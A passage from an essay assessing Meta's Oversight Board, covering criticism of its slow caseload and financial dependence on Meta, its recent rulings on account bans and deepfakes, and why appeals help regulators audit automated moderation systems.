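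Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, published in December 2025, is much more critical of the Board, faulting it for taking few cases, sometimes needing most of a year to decide one, and staying silent about scandals that no case had raised. It also reports that Meta surprised the Board in January 2025 by announcing that it would permit some kinds of hate speech. Meta's control over its policies is a serious weakness for precedent, because Meta can lose a case and then rewrite the policy that the ruling interpreted. Legislatures can also override courts by changing the law, but they aren't usually the losing party in the case.

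The Board also depends on Meta for money. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its beginnings, told Platformer that this makes members less willing to push back. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the company has since committed more money. Meta can't withdraw what it has already committed, so it can't use that money to punish members for a particular ruling, but they may still worry about the next round of funding. Klonick gave the Board a C, but would still have set it up.

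### Reviewing mass decisions one at a time

Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts meant much by themselves. Carozza thinks they matter when the Board links them to wider problems. He also thinks the comparison with a court has held the Board back, because courts wait for cases and decide only those.

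The Board has lately been moving away from that model. It has reviewed Meta's policy on disabling accounts for the first time, and MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the ruling set out principles for Meta and rival companies, including a fair appeals process. In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it attached nine recommendations to the two cases. A month later the Board published a statement by its co-chairs about Meta's handling of elections and of an Instagram account called "No Kings" (Oversight Board, 2026), which a court would be very unlikely to do.

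Carozza's criticism applies to more than social media. A single case can prove that an error happened, but not how often. Reviewers see only the cases that people chose to appeal, which was Huq's objection too. By the time a reviewer rules, the software has repeated the error, perhaps thousands of times. A regulator who wants to know whether a system works should measure its error rate and examine how its owners built and tested it.

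But appeals can show the regulator where to look. A random sample of Meta's removals or an audit of its image banks would probably have missed one Colombian cartoon, but 215 people, all unpaid, identified it by appealing. The Board then used their case to ask Meta 26 questions about how the banks worked, and Meta fully answered 24. Meta also told the Board how many posts the software had removed but barred it from publishing the number. The reviewer in the invented city should have the same power to question the people who run the income module, and should be free to publish their answers.
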